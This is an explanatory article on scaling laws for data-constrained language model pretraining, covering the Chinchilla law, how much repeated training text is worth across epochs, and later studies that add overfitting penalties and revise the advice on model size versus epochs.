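# Repeating data and scaling laws for data-constrained language models

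## Why training text runs short, and why models read it only once

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers build most of its ability through pretraining, in which they run a neural network over an enormous body of writing and adjust it to better predict what comes next. The computing power used for pretraining has grown much faster than the supply of writing, and one response is to run the same text through the model more than once. Research on data-constrained scaling studies how much a second or a tenth pass helps compared with fresh text, and how large a model should be when fresh text is limited. The best-known study is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, which extends an older formula known as the Chinchilla law.

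### How pretraining works

Software first splits the text into tokens, the units that a model processes. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "highest", which one widely used method splits into "high" and "est". On average, a token is about 0.8 of an English word.

The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The higher the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the lower the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. The training program then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and moves on to the next batch of text.

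Three quantities describe such a run. N is the number of parameters, D is the total number of training tokens the run processes, and C is the compute, or number of arithmetic operations. C is about 6 × N × D because, for each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and calculating the adjustments takes about four more.

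One full pass over the training data is an epoch. In a one-epoch run, D equals the number of unique tokens, U. Four epochs over the same dataset make D four times U. Repeating data risks overfitting, where the model learns the training text so closely that its predictions on other text get worse. Researchers who repeat data therefore measure loss on text held out from training.

### The Chinchilla law

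Until 2022, text did not seem to be the scarce resource. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and trained most of the largest models of the next two years on around 300 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens,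 and it beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

The law that came out of these runs predicts the loss L of a finished model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss any model can reach, and it is above zero because the preceding text rarely determines the next word. The second term is the loss added when a model is too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by too little training text, and it shrinks as D grows. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results of actual runs. The formula does not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs of less than one epoch. They left the multi-epoch case for future work.

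A developer can use a given amount of compute to train a bigger model or to train on more tokens, and loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND, where C is compute, N is parameters and D is tokens, gives C = 0.3 × D². The text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute requires ten times more text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by about 3 percent. At those rates, the text needed doubles every year.

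Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate the demand for text with MT-NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model trained on 270 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla law, a model of that size would need 11 trillion tokens, about forty times as many, or more than 30 terabytes of text. That estimate depends on the method used. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods, which gave 11.0, 13.4 and 43.5 trillion tokens for a model of 520 billion parameters. All three figures are far more than anyone was using in 2022, but the largest is about four times the smallest.

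Developers can train a model on more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimizes loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use will often train a smaller model for much longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter. This practice makes models cheaper to run but requires much more text.

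### What a shortage costs: a worked example

The constants depend on the text. For C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the law to 54 of the earlier runs and got:

L = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1488/D^0.353

At about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 8.7 billion parameters would train on 178 billion tokens. Suppose the developer has only a quarter of that, 44 billion, and trains on it once.

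| Fresh tokens | Floor | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 billion | 1.87 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2.19 |
| 44 billion | 1.87 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 2.29 |

The shortage raises the loss by about 4.7 percent. A model with a loss of 2.19 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in nine, and a model with a loss of 2.29 gives it about one in ten. Most of the loss is the floor, which training cannot reduce, and the shortage increases the rest by nearly a third.

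Repetition has to close this gap. If the developer runs the 44 billion tokens through the model four times, the run again processes about 178 billion tokens and uses the same compute as the first row. The loss would be 2.19 if repeated tokens were as good as fresh ones, and would stay at 2.29 if they didn't help at all.

Enlarging the model is another way out on paper, but there is little reason to trust the formula's prediction here. It predicts that a model of roughly 140 billion parameters would reach a loss of 2.19 on 44 billion fresh tokens, for about four times the compute. That is only a third of a token per parameter. The formula's terms are added together, so a given increase in parameters lowers the predicted loss by the same amount however little text there is. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that this would hold even for a dataset of a single token, from which nine billion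 extra parameters could not learn anything more.

Even within its normal range, the fit is best treated as an illustration, because the broad shape of the law has held up better than any particular set of numbers in it. Hoffmann and colleagues got different constants from their own mixture of text, with a floor of 1.69 and exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. They also reported a very narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that links model size to compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partially reconstructed the original data, disputes their confidence intervals.

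### Two kinds of scarcity

For the largest models, the limit is the whole public web. Estimates of when they will run short of text rest mostly on projections of how fast training budgets will grow and how much usable text exists. Scarcity also depends on how strictly developers filter. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that for GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text and kept 570 gigabytes after filtering. A developer who runs short can loosen the filter and accept somewhat lower-quality text.

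Small languages and specialist fields are already short of training text, and crawling more of the web does not help much if the text was never written. Muennighoff and colleagues note that a web corpus filtered for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian may hold on the order of 100 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 5 million parameters, well over a thousand times smaller than the one in the example above. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe the same problem in mathematics and code, where the available datasets are often orders of magnitude smaller than the compute budget could use.

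Some developers need much more repetition than others. A developer with a quarter of the web text they need would have to train on it for four epochs. Someone training a billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of Basque would need 200 epochs to reach the Chinchilla ratio, so evidence that a few epochs are harmless is much less useful to them.

### The one-epoch habit

Repeating data is common in most of machine learning, and early language models were trained for many epochs. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) listed 100 epochs for the first GPT, 40 for Google's BERT and either 20 or 100 for GPT-2, and argued that this repetition was wasteful.

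In the main experiment, Komatsuzaki trained a model of 45 million parameters on 45 million tokens for ten epochs, and an identical model on 450 million tokens for one epoch. The ten-epoch model took 65,000 training steps to reach its best loss. The one-epoch model matched that loss after 20,000 steps, a speedup of 3.3 times. Across three model sizes, the speedup ranged from 1.9 to 3.3 times.

Komatsuzaki's explanation was that fresh text is more varied, and that a model cannot overfit to a passage it never sees twice. Because each batch is new to the model, the training loss shows how well it predicts unseen text. Developers can also drop the techniques that guard against overfitting, which only slow down a single-pass run.

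All of this assumes that more text is available, as it was in 2019. Komatsuzaki remarked that the 40-gigabyte dataset behind GPT-2 would be easy to enlarge, given the number of pages on the internet. The experiment found that fresh text works better than repeated text, but it did not compare repeating text with stopping early, which is the choice a developer faces when fresh text runs out. The results also hinted that the first few repeats do less damage, since the advantage of fresh text fell to between 1.5 and 2.6 times over five epochs instead of ten.

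Worries about duplicates also discouraged developers from repeating data. Web crawls contain many copied pages, and developers remove them partly because models tend to memorize repeated passages and can reproduce them word for word, which is a privacy problem when the passages are personal. Another reason is that copies in the held-out text make overfitting harder to detect. After removing accidental repeats, few teams wanted to add deliberate ones. In 2022 Hernandez and colleagues strengthened the case against repetition by finding that repeating just 0.1 percent of the training data 100 times did significant harm. But their experiment repeated a small part of the data many times, whereas an extra epoch repeats all of it equally, so the effects may differ.

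Developers avoided repeating the whole corpus, but they sometimes repeated parts of it. The GPT-3 team had enough web text to avoid using any of it twice, but still trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times, accepting a little overfitting in return for better text. Chinchilla's training run also included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia.

### The exception: Galactica

The exception was *Galactica*, by Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) at Meta AI. They wanted a model for science and chose a curated corpus over a general web crawl. Its 106 billion unique tokens came from 48 million papers, along with textbooks, code, encyclopedias and databases of proteins and chemicals. That was too few for a model of the size they planned, so they repeated the data and trained on 450 billion tokens, about 4.25 epochs.

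Held-out loss kept falling through four epochs for all five model sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Only the largest model showed signs of overfitting, at the start of the fifth epoch, and Taylor and colleagues stopped the run there. Scores on 57 general tasks, most of them unrelated to science, also kept improving. They called these results unexpected given the research on repeated tokens, and suspected that either the quality of the corpus or the nature of scientific text was responsible, but did not test which.

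Muennighoff and colleagues later argued that the team had stopped training too soon. In their own runs, the loss sometimes jumped at the start of an epoch and then started falling again. They also calculated that a model of 40 billion parameters, trained for almost 13 epochs, would have been a better use of the same compute. That figure comes from a formula fitted to web pages, not scientific papers. Lovelace and colleagues have since disputed the formula's general result that smaller models trained for more epochs make better use of compute.

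Galactica showed that a model can keep improving over several passes, at least on a clean scientific corpus. It did not show how much of the possible improvement the repeats delivered, because Taylor and colleagues had no matching model trained on 450 billion fresh tokens. In terms of the worked example, they knew that the loss had dropped below 2.29 but not how close it had come to 2.19. They could hardly have trained the matching model at full size, since they lacked the additional scientific text. A year later, Muennighoff and colleagues made this kind of comparison by starting with plenty of text and withholding most of it from some of the models. They found that repeating text a few times was almost as good as using fresh text.

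## The 2023 experiments and the formula for a repeated token's value

Muennighoff and colleagues at Hugging Face, Harvard and the University of Turku trained more than 400 models with about 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters. Their largest runs processed 900 billion tokens, and they trained some models for as many as 1,500 passes over the data. The study appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023, and the 2025 journal version has the same formula, constants and scores.

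### Fixed compute and fixed data

To measure how much repetition hurts performance, the team kept compute fixed for each model size by training on the same total number of tokens, and varied only how many of them were unique. The Galactica team couldn't make this comparison. The 8.7-billion-parameter model, for example, always trained on 178 billion tokens, which could be 178 billion unique tokens seen once, 44 billion seen four times or 4 billion seen 44 times. The 2.8-billion-parameter model always trained on 55 billion tokens, and the 4.2-billion-parameter model on 84 billion.

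Other experiments used a fixed amount of unique data (100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens) and varied both model size and the number of epochs. They tested how to spend extra compute when no more text is available.

In the fixed-compute runs, each smaller dataset was a subset of the larger ones, so a four-epoch model couldn't do worse than a one-epoch model just because it drew worse pages. Every epoch covered the whole dataset in a new order. Most runs used C4, and the team repeated the fixed-compute runs on OSCAR, a noisier collection of web pages.

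The researchers kept most training settings at commonly used values, including a weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay pulls parameters toward zero, which limits overfitting. They warned that the benefit of extra epochs may depend heavily on such settings, and left that question for others to explore.

### What repetition cost

Fresh text gave a lower loss than repeated text at every model size, but the difference was tiny for the first few epochs. The 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss 0.5 percent higher than the one trained once on 178 billion. In the worked example above, stopping after one pass over the 44 billion tokens raised the predicted loss by 4.7 percent. If that prediction is about right, the three additional passes eliminated roughly nine-tenths of that increase.

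The team also gave the models 19 tests of language ability, such as answering science questions and choosing the right ending for a story. They rescaled the scores so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model on C4, they trained five copies at each setting, with different random seeds, and averaged the results:

| Epochs | Unique tokens | Average score |
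|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 billion | 20.9 |
| 4 | 14 billion | 20.6 |
| 7 | 9 billion | 19.7 |
| 14 | 4 billion | 19.2 |
| 44 | 1.25 billion | 14.1 |

The standard error of the one-epoch average is 0.4, so the drop at four epochs is within the noise. Even at 14 epochs, the model lost less than two points while using about a fourteenth of the text. On OSCAR, however, the same model's average fell from 19.4 to 18.2 at four epochs. That drop is almost twice the standard error of the difference, although the team did not consider it significant.

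Loss is a more sensitive measure than these averages, because several of the tests were too hard for models of this size, which scored close to zero however much text they were trained on.

### Code and filtered text as substitutes

The team used the same tests to compare repetition with other ways of making up for missing text, including adding computer code. They trained 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens, replacing 0 to 90 percent of the C4 text with Python.

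When Python made up 50 percent of the training data, the average score was 23.8, compared with 22.1 for text alone. Most of that gain came from bAbI, a test that requires keeping track of where people are in a very short story. The bAbI score rose from 0 to 23.2, possibly because code teaches a model to track changing values. Without bAbI, the average was 23.8 with Python and 23.4 for text alone, so adding code did not lower the average on the other tests. Beyond 50 percent Python, scores on language tasks declined.

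The study's most optimistic number comes from this result. A developer who doubles a dataset by adding an equal amount of code, then trains on the mixture for four epochs, has eight times as many usable tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues expected these to be as good as eight times as much unique data. But this estimate multiplies the results of two separate experiments, and the code result was weaker in the smaller model. At 2.8 billion parameters, replacing half of C4 with Python lowered the average score excluding bAbI from 22.0 to 20.1. Only test scores support the estimate, since the loss on ordinary text got worse as the share of code rose.

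Later work points to a smaller share of code. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pooled results from existing models, found that models reason best in natural language with 15 to 25 percent code. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), raising the share from 25 to 45 percent in a model with a billion parameters reduced accuracy on commonsense and inference tasks. Code can still stretch a dataset, but doubling it with code looks excessive for a developer who mainly cares about language.

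The team tested whether repeating good text is better than training on mediocre text once. They kept the quarter of C4 that a small model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and trained on it for about two epochs. The 4.2-billion-parameter model scored 25.3 with filtering and 22.2 without, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model hardly benefited. Removing documents with duplicated passages helped on OSCAR but not on C4. The team recommended filtering only noisy datasets.

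### Deriving the formula

Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla law, D, with effective data, D′, which is the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text. They assumed that each pass over the data is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before.

Call that fraction δ. The first pass over U unique tokens is worth U, the second is worth (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. After R extra epochs, the total is:

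D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

This is a geometric series, which has a standard sum:

D′ = U + U × [(1 − δ)/δ] × [1 − (1 − δ)^R]

As R grows, the last bracket approaches 1, so the repeats can never be worth more than (1 − δ)/δ times the original dataset. The team named this limit R*. When δ is small, 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/R*), and substituting that gives the published formula:

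D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

With no repeats, D′ equals U and the formula reduces to the ordinary law. For a few repeats, D′ is close to U × (1 + R), so repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones. The team estimated from their training runs that R* is about 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the previous one.

| Epochs | Effective data (D′/U) | Value of the latest repeat, compared with fresh text |
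|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 94% |
| 4 | 3.73 | 82% |
| 8 | 6.62 | 63% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 38% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0% |

Four epochs are worth 3.73 epochs of fresh text, which is the basis for the rule that four passes over the same text are nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. The label "At 40 epochs, repeating is worthless" on one of the paper's charts is easy to misread. It means that another epoch would add almost nothing, though by the formula the first 40 together are worth about 15 times as much as one.

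The paper calls R* roughly the "half-life" of repeated data, but the term is imprecise. After R* = 15.4 extra epochs, repeated tokens have been worth 63 percent as much as fresh ones on average, and the latest repeat is worth 37 percent. The value of the latest repeat falls to half that of a fresh token after about 10.7 extra epochs, and the average falls to half after about 24.5.

### Excess parameters

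A second correction applies to models that are too large for their data, because the Chinchilla law overestimates how well they perform. Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that excess parameters lose value in the same way as repeated tokens.

They started from the model size that would be optimal for one pass over the unique tokens, which for C4 is 0.051 parameters per token, or one for every 20 tokens. Call this U_N. If the actual model has N parameters, the excess is R_N = N/U_N − 1, and the effective number of parameters is:

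N′ = U_N × [1 + 5.3 × (1 − e^(−R_N/5.3))]

The constant is 5.3 for excess parameters and 15.4 for repeated tokens, so excess parameters lose their value much sooner. However large the model is, its effective size can't exceed 6.3 times the optimal size.

Both corrections apply to the 8.7-billion-parameter model with 44 billion unique tokens. The optimal size for that much text is about 2.3 billion parameters, so most of the model is excess, and it counts as a model of about 7.3 billion parameters. Four passes over the text count as 166 billion fresh tokens instead of 178 billion. Putting both numbers into the law raises the predicted loss from 2.190 to 2.205, or about 0.7 percent. The team observed an increase of 0.5 percent.

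About three-quarters of the predicted increase comes from the discount on parameters, so the 3.73 in the table understates how much repetition hurts this model. According to the fitted curve, the same model could have reached the observed loss with a single pass over roughly 150 billion fresh tokens. At this point on the curve, a half-percent difference in loss corresponds to almost 30 billion tokens.

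### How firm is the constant?

The team kept the five constants of the C4 law and estimated only the two new ones, using 182 runs of up to 500 epochs. The new formula explained 78 percent of the variation in loss (an R² of 0.78), while treating repeats as fresh text explained only 14 percent. Some discount is clearly necessary, but its size depends a great deal on how the formula handles excess parameters. The paper reports several versions fitted to the same runs, and they imply very different values for heavily repeated text:

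| Version of the formula | R² | D′/U at 4 epochs | D′/U at 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount on repeated data only | 0.74 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Both discounts, as published | 0.78 | 3.7 | 15.2 |
| Both discounts, exact geometric series | 0.81 | 3.9 | 33 |

The exact series fits slightly better than the published approximation, and it attributes nearly all the damage to excess parameters. The team preferred the approximation because it has fewer terms and is easier to interpret. That choice is reasonable for a handful of epochs, where the two nearly agree. At 40 epochs they differ by a factor of two, so the figure of 15.4 should not be treated as a measured property of text.

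Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided the problem by measuring the value of repeats without a fitted formula. For each model size, they trained models for one epoch on different amounts of fresh text, then found how much fresh text gave the same loss as a run with repeated text. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh ones. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in models trained on 300.

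That point is about 25 epochs with the published constant, and between five and six with the version that discounts only data. The second figure is the fairer comparison, since Chai and Xiong attribute the whole penalty for repetition to the repeated tokens. Their models were small, with at most 361 million parameters in these runs, and were trained without weight decay, which probably increased that penalty. Even so, their results are much better evidence for the 2023 finding that early repeats are almost as good as fresh text than for its finding that many later epochs are still useful.

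### More epochs or a bigger model?

The fixed-data runs showed that a single pass can leave much of the data unlearned. For 100 million unique tokens, the Chinchilla law gives a model size of about 7 million parameters. Trained for one epoch, that model reached a loss of 8.10. The best model had a loss of 3.72, using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs and about 7,000 times as much compute.

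This improvement is so large partly because the starting point was poor. At the batch size the team used, one pass over 100 million tokens gives a model only about 190 updates, and the C4 law predicts a loss of about 6.1 for that run. With 1.5 billion unique tokens, the improvement was smaller, from 4.36 to 2.86.

A developer with more compute than the available text calls for can use the extra on a larger model, more epochs or both. Under the 2023 formula, model size and the number of epochs should grow together at first. Once the model is several times larger than is optimal for the amount of text, additional parameters lose value faster than additional epochs, so the number of epochs should grow slightly faster than the model.

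Muennighoff and colleagues tested this advice with 25 billion unique tokens and enough compute to train the 8.7-billion-parameter model for 7.1 epochs. With the same compute, they trained a 27 percent smaller model, with 6.3 billion parameters, for 9.7 epochs. The smaller model had a loss of 2.359, against 2.376 for the larger one, and an average test score of 25.9, against 23.5. It also needs less compute to run.

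This is thin support for a general rule because it comes from one pair of models, and nearly two-thirds of the difference in test scores came from a single 56-question test on which the larger model did far worse than guessing. The difference in loss is better evidence, but the formula doesn't explain it well. With the published constants, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.22 for both models, only about 0.001 lower for the smaller one. These predictions are about 0.14 too low, an error much larger than the difference between the models. When the team plotted predictions against their fixed-compute results, they shifted each curve to match the model trained on fresh text, so the plot tests how quickly loss rises with repetition, not its absolute level.

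Others have since given different advice. Chai and Xiong predict that model size and epochs should grow at about the same rate until loss stops improving, and Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs when compute is plentiful.

### The runs left out of the fit

The formula is built so that its predicted loss levels off but never rises as a developer adds epochs or parameters. In the experiments, the loss sometimes rose. Models trained on 100 million tokens got worse at around 200 epochs before improving again, a pattern known as double descent. In single-epoch runs on the same amount of text, models with more than 2 billion parameters had a higher loss than models with 200 million to 1 billion.

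Muennighoff and colleagues removed most such runs before estimating their constants. They acknowledged that they could not identify all of them, because for some datasets they had trained only one model and could not tell whether its loss was already rising. They argued that predicting exactly how much the loss would rise had little practical use, because better safeguards against overfitting would prevent the increase and a developer could in any case stop training or choose a smaller model.

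The researchers also tried a version of the formula that allows loss to rise, fitted to 296 runs including the bad ones. They dropped it because it predicted that repeated data would keep its value for much longer than it did. Stopping a run early doesn't produce the same model as planning a shorter run, because each run gradually reduced the size of its updates on a schedule set for its full length.

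The omission affects the fixed-compute experiments too. In some of the 44-epoch runs, the loss began to rise partway through training, and the formula predicted a final loss well below the actual one.

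## When repeated text stops helping or does harm

The 2023 formula never predicts that repeating text will raise the loss above that of a single pass over the same text, but in real runs it sometimes does. Of the 80 multi-epoch runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text by a model of the same size, 21 ended with a higher loss despite using more compute. These 21 included every 16-epoch run with 20 or fewer training tokens per parameter.

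### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues proposed a formula in which loss can rise. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs, then used it to predict the others as if every repeated token were fresh. The actual losses were higher. The gap grew with the number of epochs and the size of the model, and shrank as the amount of unique text increased. Their simplest formula adds one term for it:

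L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

D includes the repeats, so repeated tokens count as much as new ones in the third term. The last term is the overfitting penalty. R is the number of extra epochs, so the penalty is zero for a single pass. N/U is the number of parameters per unique token. A model with more parameters has more room to memorize particular passages, and a larger dataset is harder to memorize. P sets the overall size of the penalty and came out at 0.023 for these runs.

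This formula explained 95 percent of the variation in loss among the 81 multi-epoch runs (R² = 0.95). The older method of discounting repeats explained 58 percent when refitted to the same runs. A version with four constants, in which each additional epoch does more damage than the one before, explained 99 percent. Researchers can observe only the total loss, so "full value minus a penalty" describes the formula and does not establish what happens inside the model.

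Another epoch helps as long as it lowers the third term by more than it raises the penalty. Substituting D = U × (1 + R) and setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives the best number of epochs, 1 + R:

(1 + R)^(1+β) = β × B × U^(1−β) / (P × N)

For a model of 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, with P = 0.023, B = 4,964 and β = 0.427, the right-hand side is about 21 and the best number of epochs is about 8.4. The losses below are a calculation from the one-parameter fit, not measurements:

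| Epochs | Cost of limited text | Overfitting penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 3.36 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 3.36 |

Training for sixteen epochs gives about the same loss as training for four, but uses four times the compute. In the four-constant version, the penalty is smaller at eight epochs, about 0.13, but rises more steeply afterwards. The loss in this version is also lowest at about eight epochs.

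The size of the penalty varies much more between studies than its general shape. Lovelace and colleagues also fitted their formula to the published 2023 runs, where it again explained more of the variation among multi-epoch runs than the older formula (94 percent against 87 percent). But P was only 0.003, about an eighth as large. With the constants from those runs, the same calculation puts the minimum at roughly 70 epochs instead of 8. Both teams used a weight decay of 0.1, so weight decay cannot explain the difference. One possible cause, which neither team tested, is that Lovelace and colleagues updated their models after about every 65,000 tokens, roughly eight times as often as the 2023 team, which gave each epoch more chances to fit the same passages.

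### Larger models or more epochs?

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers with spare compute to put slightly more of it into extra epochs than into a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues traced that advice to the base scaling law on which the 2023 formula was built. Muennighoff's team had taken the law's constants from earlier runs by Hoffmann and colleagues, which also used C4 but processed the text differently and ran on different code. With those constants, the law explained only 71 percent of the variation among the team's own 29 single-epoch runs, which involved no repetition, while a law fitted to those runs explained 99 percent.

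With the new base law, the constant for excess parameters rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which effectively removes the discount on those parameters. The discount had mostly been compensating for a poor base law. Without it, the best model is larger than the Chinchilla law suggests and trains for fewer epochs, which reverses the earlier advice.

The formula favors larger models even though its penalty grows with model size. At fixed compute, a developer who doubles the model must halve the epochs. In the four-constant version, the penalty grows with the 1.68th power of extra epochs but only the 1.35th power of model size, so this trade reduces the penalty.

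Lovelace and colleagues tested the advice by training the model that each formula recommended. This comparison used 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations:

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2023 formula | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The largest model clearly performed best, and it also performed best in the two other comparisons, which used smaller budgets.

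At standard weight decay, however, even the recommended way to use more compute eventually stopped working. With 50 percent more compute and the same text, the new formula selected a 5-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs, whose perplexity of 18.16 was worse than the 2.2-billion-parameter model's. Similarly, with 250 million unique tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a 700-million-parameter model that used half the compute.

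The reversal also does not contradict the result of the 2023 team's test, in which a model of 6.3 billion parameters beat one of 8.7 billion on 25 billion unique tokens. With the constants fitted to the 2023 runs, the one-parameter penalty formula also favors the smaller model, predicting a loss of 2.341 for it and 2.345 for the larger one. These predictions are much closer to the observed losses of 2.359 and 2.376 than those of the 2023 formula.

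Muennighoff and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism by pointing out that a developer can avoid a rising loss by stopping training or regularizing. This is reasonable practical advice, but developers choose the length of a run before it starts, so they need to estimate when the loss will begin to rise. A formula that doesn't model the rise can't give them that estimate.

Chai and Xiong give a third answer, that model size and epochs should grow together, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. This keeps the run at 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter. Their predicted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs with 500 million unique tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs with a billion. Beyond those points, extra compute raises the predicted loss however the developer divides it between model size and epochs, at least within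 the range the prediction covers.

The two recommendations apply to different ranges. Chai and Xiong derived theirs from runs with at least five training tokens per parameter, while the winning 2.2-billion-parameter model above had about 0.7. They suggest that a developer who has passed their minimum might still gain from a much larger model trained for fewer epochs, as Lovelace and colleagues found. Before the minimum, the choice hardly matters, since ignoring the harm from repetition when choosing the model size raised Chai and Xiong's predicted loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte.

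### When a repeat falls to half its value

A second epoch was nearly as good as fresh text at every training budget that Chai and Xiong tried, but the value of later epochs depended on the number of training tokens per parameter, D/N, with repeats included in D. The average repeated token falls to half the value of a fresh one after about this many epochs:

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

That is between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, slightly more than they measured, and between ten and eleven at 300. Model size made little difference at a fixed D/N.

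Models tolerate more repetition as the budget of text per parameter grows, because the damage from repetition falls faster than the usefulness of fresh text does. On average, the repeats in an eight-epoch run were worth nothing or less at five tokens per parameter, but about 65 percent as much as fresh text at 300.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, infer the opposite trend. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and fitted a version of the effective-data formula in which R*, the limit on what repeats can add, varies with the model and the dataset. In their fit, repeats lose value as tokens per parameter rise and as models get larger. Extrapolating from this fit, they recommend four epochs only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 fresh tokens per parameter, and fewer for larger models or datasets.

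Chai and Xiong think Qin and colleagues' method may be partly responsible. Qin and colleagues worked backwards from a fitted law to find how much fresh text would give the observed loss. Once a model has seen a lot of text, more of it barely changes the loss, so an error of a few thousandths in the loss the law predicts causes a large error in the estimated amount of text. When Chai and Xiong applied the same method to their own runs, they found no consistent trend with tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's direct measurements are the better evidence. But Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, to as high as 1.6, while Chai and Xiong used none, so the trend could still differ for models with strong protection against overfitting.

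### Why larger models can seem less tolerant

Some earlier results made repetition look much more harmful than the 2023 study did. In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained T5 models, which learn by filling in missing stretches of text. The models saw 34 billion tokens of C4 once, 537 million tokens 64 times or 134 million tokens 256 times. Repetition hurt the larger models more. T5-XL (about 2.8 billion parameters) did worse on the smallest dataset than T5-Large (under 800 million) did on the middle one.

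Xue and colleagues also separated model size from compute. Some of their models reused parameters in several layers, and others had extra parameters active for only some of the tokens. With compute held about constant, models with more parameters overfitted more. Adding compute without adding parameters did not clearly make overfitting worse, which supports a penalty that depends on the parameter count N.

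The conflict with the 2023 study mostly disappears when one compares the quantity in the overfitting penalty, R × N/U (extra epochs times parameters per unique token). Four epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter give 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, while T5-XL on the smallest dataset gives about 5,300. Chai and Xiong found that the loss added by repetition was almost proportional to this quantity across their runs, even though they used a different training method and no weight decay. At 0.6, the added loss is about 0.01 bits per byte, consistent with the finding that four epochs add almost no loss.

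The same quantity explains why studies disagree about model size. If the dataset stays the same, a larger model has more parameters per unique token and overfits sooner. Chai and Xiong trained eight model sizes on the same billion tokens, and the five largest reached their lowest loss at these points:

| Parameters | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 7.9 |
| 511 million | 5.8 |
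| 1 billion | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 |

In another series, they gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, so the dataset grew with the model. The best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Developers should therefore plan fewer epochs for a larger model only if they can't enlarge the dataset in proportion. The exact epoch counts are less reliable than this pattern. The 511-million-parameter model in the table had about two unique tokens per parameter and did best at 5.8 epochs, while the models with slightly more text per parameter did best at about four.

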